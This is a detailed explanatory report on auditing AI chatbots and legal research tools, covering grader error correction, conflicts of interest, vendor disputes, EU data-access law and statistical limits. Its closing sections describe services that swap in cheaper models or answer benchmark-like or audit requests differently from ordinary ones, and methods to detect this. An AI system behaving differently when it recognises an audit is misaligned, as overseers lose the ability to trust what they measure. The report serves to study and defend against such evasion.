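The same study shows how to include this uncertainty in the published margin. It resampled its 82 scientific papers 10,000 times, each time varying the grader's error rates at random and recalculating the result. The final range therefore reflected both the grader's mistakes and the similarity of comparisons from the same paper. The calculation still assumed that the grader made errors at the same rate on comparisons between two human reviewers, which was untested because the 94 examples included no such comparisons.

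### DeepTRACE

Some audits involve too many judgements for people to make. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues used public websites to put 303 questions to nine AI search and "deep research" products (the latter search at length and write reports). Their results describe the products as of 27 August 2025. They compared each statement in an answer with every source the product had listed, which required about 80,000 checks. A person spending a minute on each would need more than 1,300 hours, so GPT-5 did the checking.

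The researchers then compared the grader with human annotators on two samples of 100 cases each. Annotators' ratings of how confident an answer sounded had a correlation of 0.72 with the grader's. Annotators' judgments of whether a source supported a statement had a correlation of 0.62 with the grader's, but with so few cases the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.48 to 0.73.

A correlation of 0.62 doesn't show whether the grader was too lenient or too strict, and the main text of the paper doesn't give separate rates for the two kinds of error. The difference can be large. Suppose half of all citations really support their statements. Each of these invented graders would have a correlation of 0.62 with the correct answers:

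| Grader | Good citations it approves | Bad citations it approves | Citation accuracy it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 81% | 19% | 50% |
| Lenient | 95% | 36% | about 65% |
| Strict | 64% | 5% | about 35% |

The products' published citation accuracy ranged from 31% for GPT-5's web search to 79% for its deep research mode. A grader that was equally lenient or strict with every product could shift all these figures without changing their order, so the audit is better evidence of large differences between products than of any product's exact score. GPT-5 also graded products from its own maker, but simple favouritism can't explain why one of them came last and another first.

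Narayanan Venkit and colleagues acknowledge that the scale of their study required an automated grader, and say they don't treat its output as the truth. The paper also contains an error unrelated to the grader, since it gives the citation accuracy of Gemini's deep research mode as 50.3% in a table and 40.3% in the text.

### A grader that missed most of the pushback

An automated grader can agree well with people overall and still miss most examples of one important behaviour. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how chatbots respond to people who disclose distress, ask for help or express strong beliefs. Their data was about 47,000 turns of conversation with Replika, Character.AI and a research chatbot running on GPT-4.1. Gemini 3 Flash sorted the chatbots' replies into seven types, such as advice, follow-up questions and emotional validation. One type covered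 pushback, setting a boundary and referring the user to outside help.

Two of the researchers independently labelled 300 exchanges. Gemini's agreement (kappa) was 0.70 with one researcher and 0.59 with the other, while the two researchers' agreement with each other was 0.66. By this measure, Gemini was about as reliable as a third human labeller.

But Gemini found only 29% of the replies that the first researcher had labelled as pushback or referral, and 34% of those that the second had. When Gemini did use this label, the first researcher agreed 85% of the time and the second 92%. It tended to label the replies it missed as emotional validation. These misses barely lowered the overall kappa because pushback was rare. Gemini labelled 2.1% of all replies as pushback or referral, compared with 46% as "other".

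Chu and colleagues therefore describe their rates of pushback as lower bounds. A rough correction multiplies the 2.1% by the share of Gemini's pushback labels that were right and divides by the share of pushback cases that Gemini found. With the first researcher's labels, this gives 2.1% × 0.85 ÷ 0.29, or about 6%. The real figure may be lower, because the 300 exchanges were not a simple random sample and Gemini's labels may have been right less often in the full set. Still, someone who took the 2.1% at face value could easily think these chatbots challenge users far less often than they do.

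The audit's finding that GPT-4.1 asked distressed users fewer follow-up questions over four weeks is more secure than its finding that the model increasingly set boundaries or referred users elsewhere. Gemini detected about 80% of the follow-up questions. If it missed the same share of the boundary-setting and referral replies every week, their increase would be real, though the measured level would be too low. But if it detected explicit referrals more easily than subtle challenges, a change in GPT-4.1's style could look like an increase in such replies.

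The researchers also had Claude Opus 4.8 relabel a fifth of the conversations. It agreed with Gemini on 76% of the chatbots' replies, and the main results held. This is useful evidence that the results don't depend on one model's quirks, but both models may overlook the same kinds of subtle pushback, so only the comparison with people could show how much Gemini had missed.

### Correcting a grader with human ratings

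Auditors can use people's ratings of a random sample to correct a grader's results for the full set. For example, they can estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity from the sample and apply the same formula as for human annotators. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this method and proposes allocating the human checks in a way that narrows the margin of error.

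The formula works badly with a weak grader. If sensitivity is 0.60 and specificity is 0.55, the denominator is only 0.15, so an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes an error of almost seven points in the corrected rate.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) compares it with another method, prediction-powered inference, which starts from the human ratings:

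- Corrected rate = human rate in the sample + λ × (grader's rate for all answers − grader's rate in the sample)

The weight λ (lambda) sets how much the grader counts. Auditors choose it to make the margin as small as possible, so a useless grader gets a weight near zero and the result is close to the human rate.

Suppose a grader flags 30% of 10,000 answers. People check a random 400 and flag 36% of them, while the grader flags 28% of the same 400. The grader is too lenient, but its lower flag rate on the sample suggests that the sample was slightly better than the full set. With λ at 1, the corrected rate is 36 + (30 − 28) = 38%.

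The grader also makes the estimate more precise. If people flagged 10% of the sampled answers that the grader had passed, and the grader flagged 2% that people had passed, both as shares of the whole sample, the margin of error is about 3.4 points. With the 400 human ratings alone, it would be 4.7 points, and people would have to rate about 755 answers to bring it down to 3.4.

When an audit covers several products, auditors can estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity once and reuse them, but only if the grader makes errors at the same rate for every product. Prediction-powered inference avoids that assumption by using human ratings of each product's answers. This is safer when products differ in style, since a grader might catch a false claim in a short Copilot reply but miss it in a long Perplexity one.

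Both methods treat the human ratings as correct, so people must make them independently. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the form showed people the grader's verdict while they chose their own label, which may have drawn them towards it. The paper acknowledges that its check for this bias had only a 35% chance of detecting a ten-point effect. It also found that the grader made 8 false alarms and missed 16 cases. These errors partly cancelled out, so the overall rate was only four points too low. A grader's overall rate can therefore be nearly correct even when it misjudges many individual answers.

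## Who may test, who pays and how companies answer

An independent auditor chooses the questions, decides how to judge the answers, and can publish the results without the company's permission. The auditor also tells readers who paid for the work and who might gain from it.

A company that controls which audits are published can mislead people even if every audit is honest. Suppose a product fails 30% of the time, and its maker pays for five audits of 100 questions each. By chance, the best of the five will typically show a failure rate of about 25%. If the company publishes only that one, readers will think the product is more reliable than it is.

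Auditors can show a company a draft and correct mistakes it points out, as long as the company can't block or rewrite the report. They can also have a stake in the result, as many people who know enough to test a product do, but readers then need to know about the stake and what the auditors did to limit its influence.

### Broadcasters who judge their own coverage

No AI company had a say in the broadcasters' 2025 audit, but the broadcasters had a lot to gain from bad results, because a high error rate supports the demands made in the audit's foreword. There, managers from the BBC and the EBU ask for more control over how AI assistants use publishers' content and for prominent links to the original articles. They also want regulators to consider how easily people can find public broadcasters' content in assistants. They warn that AI answers may be drawing readers away, and cite the Financial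 Times, which reported a fall of 25% to 30% in traffic from search.

The broadcasters took their questions from real searches, hid the assistants' names and checked that every "significant" rating had clear evidence. They also published the BBC's finding that assistants had improved, even though it did not help their case. These safeguards make it unlikely that journalists invented faults, but they may still have judged real faults too harshly, because journalists decided whether a misquotation of their own employer was minor or significant.

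People outside the newsrooms could have rated 200 of the same answers. They would have missed some errors for lack of knowledge, so the organisers could have shown them each journalist's evidence but not the journalist's rating. If the outsiders had found significant errors in about as many answers as the journalists did, the broadcasters' stake in the result would hardly matter.

### An auditor employed by Microsoft

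Two of the main researchers on the 2026 mental-health audit, in which a language model played vulnerable users, had ties to Microsoft. Matthew Nour, who supervised the project, works for Microsoft AI and owns Microsoft shares. Veith Weilnhammer is a paid consultant for the same division. Microsoft AI also paid for the doctors' ratings, and Nour ran that part of the study. A grant from the UK government's AI Security Institute paid for the simulated conversations.

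Weilnhammer and colleagues disclose all of this and state that the consultancy played no part in the study. They also released their code and data. Because Anthropic's models had played the users and graded the answers, the researchers retested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 with an OpenAI model in both roles. Claude's average score for concerning behaviour rose from 1.02 to 1.9 on a ten-point scale, still better than the 3.02 that second-placed GPT-5 received in the original test.

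That retest addresses bias by the grader, but the ties to Microsoft raise a different problem. The researchers name Microsoft's Copilot among the chatbots that people use for emotional support, yet they tested only models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta. A Microsoft employee helped rank other companies' models while Microsoft's own product got no score. The omission may have had a practical reason, since the researchers used APIs rather than consumer apps. Disclosure of the ties gives readers a reason to be careful, but only a test of Copilot would show how it compares.

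The doctors' ratings are less of a worry. Microsoft paid for them, but the doctors didn't rate any Microsoft product and had no obvious reason to favour one of the other companies.

### NewsGuard and the companies it tests

NewsGuard chooses the false claims, writes the prompts and publishes the results itself. But AI companies are also potential customers, because NewsGuard's data could help their chatbots recognise false claims. NewsGuard doesn't say in its methodology FAQ whether any of the companies it tests are customers.

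If some of the tested companies are NewsGuard's customers, that could bias its audits in either direction. Alarming results would advertise the need for NewsGuard's data, but naming a customer's chatbot as the worst could lose it a contract. This makes its policy of publishing only combined results harder to judge. NewsGuard says it combines them because all chatbots share the same flaws, and that it may start to publish individual scores as chatbots become widely used consumer products. That may be sincere, but the policy would also suit a business that didn't want to embarrass its customers. NewsGuard could remove the doubt by listing in each audit any tested company that had paid it in the past year.

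Other researchers can use the new claims and prompts that NewsGuard shares with them to check whether chatbots still repeat falsehoods. They would need the chatbots' original answers to check whether NewsGuard's ratings were fair.

### An audit of legal research tools

The companies in a 2024 audit of AI tools for lawyers answered in unusual detail. By then, several courts had reprimanded lawyers for citing cases that a chatbot had made up. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two dominant sellers of legal databases in the United States, offered AI tools that search their own collections before answering. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and a Thomson Reuters executive said that searching first reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested these claims in *Hallucination-Free?*. Most of the team worked at Stanford, but it was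 a different group from the one that had audited AI search engines in 2023.

They wrote or collected 202 questions:

- 80 on general legal research, including questions from exam practice for new lawyers
- 70 on points that vary between courts or had recently changed
- 30 on simple facts, such as which judge wrote an opinion
- 22 with a false premise, such as a request for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise reach someone's solar panels

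The team preregistered the study on 22 March 2024, before testing, by filing its design and questions with a public registry. Preregistration stops researchers from quietly dropping questions that the products answer well. The team had already tried one question, and they reworded a few others during testing, but they marked the reworded ones and found much the same results when they excluded those questions.

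The researchers graded the answers by hand, using their knowledge of law. The table applies their rubric to the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage.

| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Correct, with a source that supports it | "Yes", citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right |
| Incomplete | A refusal, or a correct answer without a source | "Yes", citing nothing |
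| Hallucinated | A false statement, or a source that doesn't support the answer | "No", or "Yes" citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning |

This definition of hallucination is broader than the one LexisNexis relied on. When the researchers asked its tool, Lexis+ AI, for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it linked to a real case decided by another judge. The link was "hallucination-free" only in that it led to a real document. The researchers' definition is much closer to what a lawyer would expect from the advertisement.

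Three people graded the answers. A fourth, who had not discussed the task with them, regraded 48 of the answers at random using only the written instructions. The new grades matched the original ones on 41 of the 48, or 85.4%, with a kappa of 0.77. With only 48 answers, the margin of error on that percentage is about 10 percentage points.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average length in words, without refusals |
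|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 219 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research (Thomson Reuters) | 42% | 25% | 33% | 350 |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | about 17% | 175 |

All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without a search tool, so searching first helped, but it did not come close to eliminating errors. Some were basic. Westlaw's tool, for example, claimed that a Nebraska court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which no state court can do.

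Ask Practical Law AI and Lexis+ AI hallucinated in a similar share of their answers, but Ask Practical Law AI left most questions without a complete answer. Among answers that were either accurate or hallucinated, about 46% of Ask Practical Law AI's were hallucinated, compared with 21% for Lexis+ AI and 44% for Westlaw's tool.

Westlaw's tool also wrote the longest answers, which gave it more chances to make a mistake. If Lexis+ AI had written 350-word answers at its own rate of errors per word, about 26% would have contained at least one error. Length could therefore explain around half of the gap between the two tools.

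### "Wrong product"

The first version of the paper, in May 2024, covered Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI but had no results for Westlaw's tool. Ask Practical Law AI searches only guides written by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers, not court decisions or statutes. Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate* reported that Thomson Reuters' product gave accurate answers only 19% of the time.

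Thomson Reuters replied that the researchers had tested the wrong product. In the company's *AI on Trial Legal Products and Their Intended Use*, product manager Emily Colbert explained that it had designed Ask Practical Law AI to decline questions its guides didn't cover. This is a good defence of the tool's many refusals but not of its false answers, since a tool designed this way should have declined those questions too.

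LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) fairly criticized the researchers for disputing the executive's "nearly zero" claim about Westlaw's tool after testing a different tool.

Magesh and colleagues had tried to test the right product, Westlaw's tool, but they report that Thomson Reuters turned down three requests for access. The company offered access only once it knew what the paper contained. Colbert says the offer came in the days before publication, while the researchers say they received access afterwards. Either way, a company that refuses access to one product is in a weak position to complain that auditors tested another.

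LexisNexis used the first version of the study as an advertisement. Its *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* (2024), dated 1 June, announced that Lexis+ AI gave accurate answers at "more than three times" the rate of Thomson Reuters' product. The comparison was correct but not very informative, because that product couldn't search court decisions. Two days later, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) released a revised version with results for Westlaw's tool, and Lexis+ AI's rate was about one and a half times that tool's.

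The revision did not help Thomson Reuters much either. Colbert had been "confident the results will be positive", but Westlaw's tool hallucinated nearly twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI, which the company had called unsuitable. Thomson Reuters had received the questions in advance, because the researchers had put them to Ask Practical Law AI first, but nothing in the results suggests that it used them to prepare.

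When a company says an auditor tested the wrong product, the auditor can usually settle the dispute by testing both products and checking what the company told customers about each. Thomson Reuters had advertised the guides behind Ask Practical Law AI as covering "all major practice areas", so a lawyer could easily have chosen that product, as the researchers did.

### "Unrealistic questions"

After the revision, Thomson Reuters changed its argument. Mike Dahn, head of product management for Westlaw, wrote that the researchers had used types of question that the company saw "very rarely or never". *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (Artificial Lawyer, 10 June 2024) reported that the company's own tests had found accuracy of about 90%. Thomson Reuters said that those tests used hundreds of real research questions, and that two lawyers graded each answer and a more senior one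 settled disagreements.

The method is respectable, but the reply did not include the questions, the grading rules or the answers. In 2026, Google made much the same objection to NPR's propaganda questions.

Both figures could be right. With 42% accuracy on questions like the researchers' and perfect accuracy on all others, Westlaw's tool would reach 90% overall only if no more than about 17% of real questions were like theirs. If Thomson Reuters also counted refusals and answers without sources as accurate, the limit would be about 30%.

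Questions like these are probably not that rare in legal research, since lawyers often need to know how a rule varies between courts or whether it has changed. The odd questions did not cause the poor results either, because the tools were most accurate on those with a false premise. Magesh and colleagues accept that their figure doesn't estimate the error rate in everyday use. They chose hard questions to test the companies' claim that hallucinations had gone away.

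To settle the dispute, Thomson Reuters could take a random sample of a few hundred real searches, remove anything that identifies a client, and let lawyers chosen by neither side grade the answers. Only the company has the records to draw such a sample.

Its first statement on the audit instead asked for researchers to set benchmarks and definitions "in partnership with those working in the industry", as quoted in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024). Companies could help make questions realistic, but letting them help define a hallucination is riskier, since the answer about Judge Wilgarten would not have counted as one under LexisNexis's definition. Magesh and colleagues call tests led by sellers a step in the right direction but far from adequate, and point out that such audits of face recognition and hiring software failed to catch serious problems.

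### "Outdated version" and "too few cases"

A third common reply is that the auditors tested an old version, and LexisNexis had grounds for it. The researchers finished testing Lexis+ AI in April 2024, and the company later released a second generation. Magesh and colleagues say that their results don't apply to the new version, and that the old one's answers had already changed while they were testing it. Auditors can answer this objection by putting the same questions to the new version. A company that says it has fixed the problem should be willing to give them access to repeat the test.

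But the company may have fixed only the published questions. Magesh and colleagues therefore withheld a random half of their 202 questions from the public release, although the companies tested in 2024 have already received the full set.

A company could also object that 202 questions are too few, and Magesh and colleagues themselves call the sample small. But the margin of error for the 33% hallucination rate of Westlaw's tool is about 6.5 percentage points, so chance can't plausibly explain the gap between that rate and the 17% for Lexis+ AI, or the gap between 42% and 90% accuracy. The objection is much stronger against results for a single type of question, such as false-premise questions, of which there were only 22.

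### Terms of service and safe harbours

The sample was small partly because the companies restricted access. LexisNexis's terms of service ban automated queries, so the researchers pasted each question into the chat window by hand. Westlaw's tool was available to law firms but not generally for research. Newer products were even harder to get. The law firm Paul Weiss, which has annual revenue of more than $2 billion, tested the legal AI product Harvey internally but published no figures. If only customers this large can test a product, smaller firms have to rely on the seller's claims.

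A product's terms can also forbid customers to publish test results. A tester who breaks the terms risks a lawsuit, but the more immediate problem may be a closed account, which can end an audit halfway through. Studies that repeat their questions over several months are especially vulnerable to this.

Some researchers have proposed a legal safe harbour, in which a company promises not to sue people who test its products in good faith and follow agreed rules. To be useful to auditors, the promise would also have to protect their accounts from closure and allow them to run automated queries and publish their findings. The main difficulty is deciding who qualifies. A company has good reason to block someone who asks a chatbot for help with a crime and then claims to be doing research. But if the company alone decides who counts as a researcher, it can favour those who are friendly to it. An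 outside body, such as a university panel, could approve testers instead.

A safe harbour protects only people who can already use the product. It would have let the researchers automate their queries to Lexis+ AI but would not have given them access to Westlaw's tool.

### What EU law offers

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to some data from the largest online platforms and search engines. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to come under these rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). The Commission gave OpenAI until January 2027 to comply, so the new duties don't yet apply in early December 2026 (European Commission, *Commission designates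 ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*).

*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes two ways for researchers to get data under the DSA. Under Article 40(4), researchers who have passed an official vetting process can request data to study "systemic risks", such as harm to elections, public health or minors, and whether the company's measures against those risks work. Under Article 40(12), other researchers, including those at non-profits, can get data that is publicly accessible on the service's interface.

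The second route is probably less useful for a chatbot than for a social network, because most chatbot conversations are private. The first could be very useful. If vetted researchers knew how often people ask ChatGPT each type of question, they could weight an audit's results to match real use, and OpenAI would find it harder to dismiss the questions as unrealistic. The non-profit AlgorithmWatch is already using Article 40(4) to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites.

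It's still unclear how much of ChatGPT the rules cover. OpenAI reported 159.1 million EU users of ChatGPT's search function, but many conversations involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the rest of the chatbot might count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. If it doesn't, researchers may be able to get data on how ChatGPT picks its news sources, but not on how it replies to someone in distress when it doesn't run a search.

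The law also requires designated services to undergo independent audits. The company hires and pays the auditor, so these are second-party audits in the older terminology. Specialist products such as Lexis+ AI have far too few users to be designated, so the law would not have helped the legal researchers.

### What an audit report should disclose

Medical researchers have a reporting checklist called CHART (Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool) for studies of the health advice that chatbots give. It covers matters such as the chatbot's version, the exact prompts, how the researchers judged the answers and who funded the work. Most of this applies equally well to audits of news or legal products. The disputes above suggest what a report on any AI product should include:

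- **Questions:** where they came from, when the auditors fixed them, and any they later reworded or dropped.
- **Product:** the exact name, the paid or free version, whether the auditors used the app or the API, the settings, and the dates of testing.
- **Omissions:** important products that the auditors left out, and why. Readers of the mental-health audit would want to know this about Copilot.
- **Rubric:** the full instructions to annotators, with a definition of any term, such as "hallucination", that the company uses differently.
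- **Annotators:** their qualifications, employers and pay, and whether they knew which product they were rating.
- **Agreement:** how often annotators agreed before they discussed their ratings, and on how many answers.
- **Results:** separate counts of right, wrong and missing answers for each product, with margins of error.
- **Money and interests:** who paid for each part of the work, and any jobs, shares, consultancies or sales that connect the auditors to a tested company or its competitors. In the legal audit, for example, one author disclosed that he advises several companies working with language models.
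- **Contact with companies:** requests for access and the replies, who saw a draft, and what changed as a result. Dates matter here, as the disagreement over when Thomson Reuters granted access shows.
- **Data:** the saved answers and individual ratings, and a note of any questions the auditors are keeping private for a later round.

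## What an outside audit can show about a closed system

Auditors can prove that a chatbot made a mistake with one saved answer, but they usually need internal company documents to prove that its maker knew about it. The table lists the claims people commonly draw from audits, roughly from easiest to hardest to support.

| Claim | Is black-box access enough? | What else the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
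| The product gave a faulty answer | Yes | A saved copy with the date and version |
| It fails on a certain share of these questions | Yes | A clear rubric and reliable annotators |
| It does worse than another product on these questions | Yes | Comparable conditions and a gap larger than the margin of error |
| Users meet the fault at a certain rate | No | Records of what users ask |
| The fault has a certain cause | Sometimes | An experiment that changes one thing, or a look inside |
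| The fault never occurs | No | No amount of testing proves this, but more of it lowers the highest plausible rate |
| The company knew | Rarely | Internal documents, witnesses or proof that somebody told the company |

The broadcasters' audit is good evidence that Copilot named a dead pope as the current one, that journalists found significant issues in 45% of the answers, and that Gemini did worse overall than the other three assistants. Readers can accept these findings without knowing how the products work internally.

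Outside auditors find it much harder to prove what a company knew. Users could tell in spring 2026 that Claude Code had got worse, but only Anthropic's own account established that one cause was a deliberate cut in the default amount of reasoning. Auditors can at least start a record by reporting a fault to the company. If the company acknowledges the report and the product still fails in the same way six months later, the company can't claim it didn't know.

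### From test questions to users

Suzgun and colleagues tested chatbots with multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC stories. Gemini 3 Flash got 4.4% of the questions wrong and GPT-5 got 15% wrong. They write that a user of Gemini 3 Flash meets an error about once in 22 questions, and a user of GPT-5 about once in seven. Those rates are right for the test, but few people ask a chatbot questions of this kind, and the rates don't apply to someone who wants help with a recipe.

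An error rate in use is a weighted average, like Stanford's overall score, but each kind of question has to be weighted by how often users ask it. An outside auditor can measure the failure rate for each kind of question, but the company has the data on how often each kind is asked.

Suppose 2% of the questions people ask a chatbot are news questions like the broadcasters', and 45% of the answers to them have a significant issue. These answers add 0.9 percentage points to the overall failure rate. If the auditor has tested nothing else, the other 98% of answers could all be fine or all be faulty, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.9% to 98.9%. Knowing the exact share of news questions doesn't narrow this range, so the auditor would have to test other kinds of question too.

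Even 0.9% might matter a great deal. A service that answers a billion questions a day would produce nine million faulty news answers daily.

The share of answers that are faulty also differs from the share of people who get one. If 5% of answers are faulty and someone asks ten questions a week, their chance of getting at least one faulty answer in a week is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. This assumes the faults are spread evenly. If they are concentrated in a few topics, fewer people will get faulty answers, but those people will get them often.

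European law may eventually give some researchers the ChatGPT usage data they need. In the meantime, auditors can publish a separate failure rate for each kind of question, so that anyone who later learns what share of usage each kind makes up can calculate the overall failure rate.

### When an audit finds nothing

Even if none of the broadcasters' 2,709 answers had contained some dangerous fault, such as a link to a scam, the assistants might still produce it. If a fault occurs at rate p, the chance of seeing no case in n independent answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance stays above 5% as long as p is below about 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

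If a product failed on 0.11% of answers (3 ÷ 2,709), it would produce about 1.1 million faulty answers per billion, and the audit of 2,709 answers would still have had a 5% chance of finding none.

The broadcasters' answers weren't independent either, because they came from only 30 questions. If they gave as much information as about 500 independent answers, the highest plausible rate would be 0.6%, or six million cases per billion answers. If the journalists noticed only half the cases, that rate would double to 1.2%.

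The same caution applies to some favorable results in published audits. In the test of ChatGPT Health, none of 128 answers about textbook emergencies recommended a later visit to a doctor instead of the emergency department. By the rule of three, the true rate of such answers could still be as high as 2.3%. The test also covered only four textbook emergencies, so it is weaker evidence about others.

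To show that a fault occurs less than once in a million answers, an auditor would need three million answers without a case. At four minutes each, as in the Stanford audit, checking them would take 200,000 hours. Auditors looking for rare faults therefore do better to use prompts designed to provoke them. One case is enough to prove that a fault exists. If auditors find none, they have some reassurance but can't put an upper limit on how often users encounter the fault, because the prompts weren't a random sample of what users ask.

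### Finding a cause from outside

Auditors who can't see inside a chatbot can still change one setting and measure the effect. Suzgun and colleagues asked the models the same questions, drawn from BBC stories for the US and Canada, with web search on and off. Switching it off cut accuracy by 31 to 46 percentage points. Grok 4, the most affected, went from 0.8 to 12.2 wrong answers a day out of 25. The experiment shows that many of the models' correct answers depended on search.

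It doesn't show why the products still got some questions wrong with search switched on. To find out, the researchers had three language models sort all 1,497 wrong answers into eight types. In 38.8% of the errors, the product had not found relevant material, and in 32.7% it had found a related page with different details. The paper attributes these two types, "over 70%" of the errors, to retrieval, meaning the search for sources.

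That figure is a fairly rough inference from the models' outputs. All three judges chose the same type for only 54.5% of the errors. For another 9.4%, each chose a different type, and a fixed order of priority decided the label. Suzgun and colleagues had not yet compared the labels with human ones, and they ask readers to treat the counts as approximate. They also concede that the types don't cleanly separate faults in the search system from faults in the model, since the model helps to write the search and choose among the results. Retrieval was probably the main problem, but an engineer still wouldn't know which part to change to fix it.

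The evidence on Hindi is more mixed. The researchers suspect that Hindi questions lead the models to English pages, which often report different details. Their evidence is that English Wikipedia was the most-cited site in answers to Hindi questions. But it received only 3.1% of the citations, just ahead of the English-language Hindustan Times at 2.5% and the Hindi outlet Aaj Tak at 2.2%, and such a small lead doesn't prove much about how the search works.

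In an appendix, Suzgun and colleagues list four possible explanations for the English sources:

- English pages may simply dominate coverage of the events.
- The models' training data may favour English.
- The search systems may rank English pages higher.
- The models may phrase their searches in a way that brings up English pages.

The researchers decline to choose between explanations for the low Hindi scores, because choosing would require access to the companies' search systems. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary that two of them wrote for their university, is less cautious and attributes the scores to search systems that "under-indexed Hindi-language journalism".

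The paper has better evidence for blaming search, though it gives that evidence little attention. The researchers also switched search off for the Hindi questions. With search on, GPT-5 got 88.6% right in English and 75.4% in Hindi. With search off, its accuracy fell by about 31 points in English but only 15 in Hindi, to roughly 58% and 60%. The gap between the languages appeared only when GPT-5 could search, so a poor grasp of Hindi is an unlikely explanation. This isn't conclusive, because the two sets contained different questions and some of the correct answers were guesses.

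An auditor without special access could test the explanation further by pasting the original Hindi article into the chat and asking the question again. If the model then answered correctly, it could read the article but had failed to find or use it the first time.

The broadcasters ran no experiment of this kind, so they could only guess why Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers. Even leaving the request for a named broadcaster's sources out of half the chats wouldn't have shown them why the request seemed to affect Gemini so much more than Copilot. Asking Gemini wouldn't have settled it either. Its explanation to the Dutch broadcaster, that Turkey's status was too well known to need a link, was also generated text and may have had nothing to do with why the link was missing.

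### Which model wrote the answer?

Auditors can also be wrong about which model they tested. Many companies sell access to models that others developed, and a seller can save money by secretly running a cheaper model than the one it advertises. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines several ways to do this. A seller might run a compressed version of the advertised model, swap models for only some requests, or use the real one whenever a request looks like a benchmark question.

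Testers can look for a swap by comparing the service's replies with those of a copy they trust. The difficulty is that honest sellers run the same model on different equipment and with different settings, so a test that objects to every difference will accuse innocent companies. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, deal with this in three steps:

1. They use the trusted copy to calculate how likely it would have been to write each reply.
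2. They adjust for temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's wording is.
3. They count the replies that still look very unlikely, and compare the count with what a range of legitimate set-ups would produce.

The test kept false alarms within its target on all 26 honest services the researchers tried. It could also detect a seller that swapped the model on 10% of requests, using a few hundred requests that cost only cents. At that swap rate, an auditor who checked only five replies would have a 59% chance of seeing none from the substitute model.

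This works for models that anyone can download, because the tester needs a copy of the model. Nobody outside OpenAI can run a trusted copy of GPT-5 to compare with ChatGPT. For closed models, the evidence has to come from the company or from the hardware. Cai and colleagues discuss chips that run a program in a sealed area and can certify which program is running. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) proposes an alternative in which a company commits to a particular model and then supplies a cryptographic proof that this model produced each reply.

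Anthropic has released a prototype for provable inference called FlashProve. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead of the proofs at 70 to 95 times. An auditor might need proofs for only a few randomly chosen replies, as long as the company couldn't predict which ones the auditor would pick.

A change of model is less of a problem for an audit of an app. If ChatGPT sends some questions to a smaller model, users get that model's answers too, so the audit has correctly measured what they get. The auditor would be wrong only if they presented the result as a score for GPT-5.

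### Products that recognise an auditor

The problem is more serious if users get worse answers than auditors do. A company that recognised an auditor could allow longer reasoning, apply stricter filters or have staff watch the account. The broadcasters' chats would have been easy to spot, since the same unusual request came before all 30 questions. There is no evidence that any of the four companies gave these chats special treatment, but the audit wasn't designed to detect it.

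Researchers have mostly studied the problem in simpler systems, such as software that approves loans. Suppose a regulator sends a bank 1,000 invented applications to check whether it approves men and women at the same rate. If the bank recognises the test applications, it can approve more women until the rates match and then go back to its usual practice.

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) analyses the worst case for the auditor, in which the company sees all the test questions at once and recognises every one. The auditor can defend against this by knowing something about what honest answers should look like. For example, a regulator that already knows which loan applicants are good risks will notice if a bank approves several hopeless ones. This works only if the bank doesn't know exactly what the regulator knows. A chatbot auditor could use answers that volunteers collected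 earlier from their own accounts for this comparison.

*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) assumes instead that a company must give the same answer whenever the auditor repeats a question. The auditor then considers every model that would have given the same answers and works out how much the measured result could vary among them. If it could vary only slightly, the company can't gain much by cheating. This method suits chatbots poorly, because they often answer a repeated question differently and are so flexible that a few thousand answers put little limit on how they might answer the next question.

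Hiding the questions from the company would prevent the problem. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) does this with cryptography, so the auditor's prior knowledge no longer has to stay secret. But the company would probably have to build such a method into its service, and a company that meant to cheat would have no reason to adopt it voluntarily.

*Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (2026) examines a related trick, in which a company improves its audit score without reducing the harm the score is supposed to measure. The paper proves a limit on such gaming that holds for every strategy its mathematical model allows. But its experiments use synthetic data, and it leaves open whether real companies would accept the cost or rules of such an audit.

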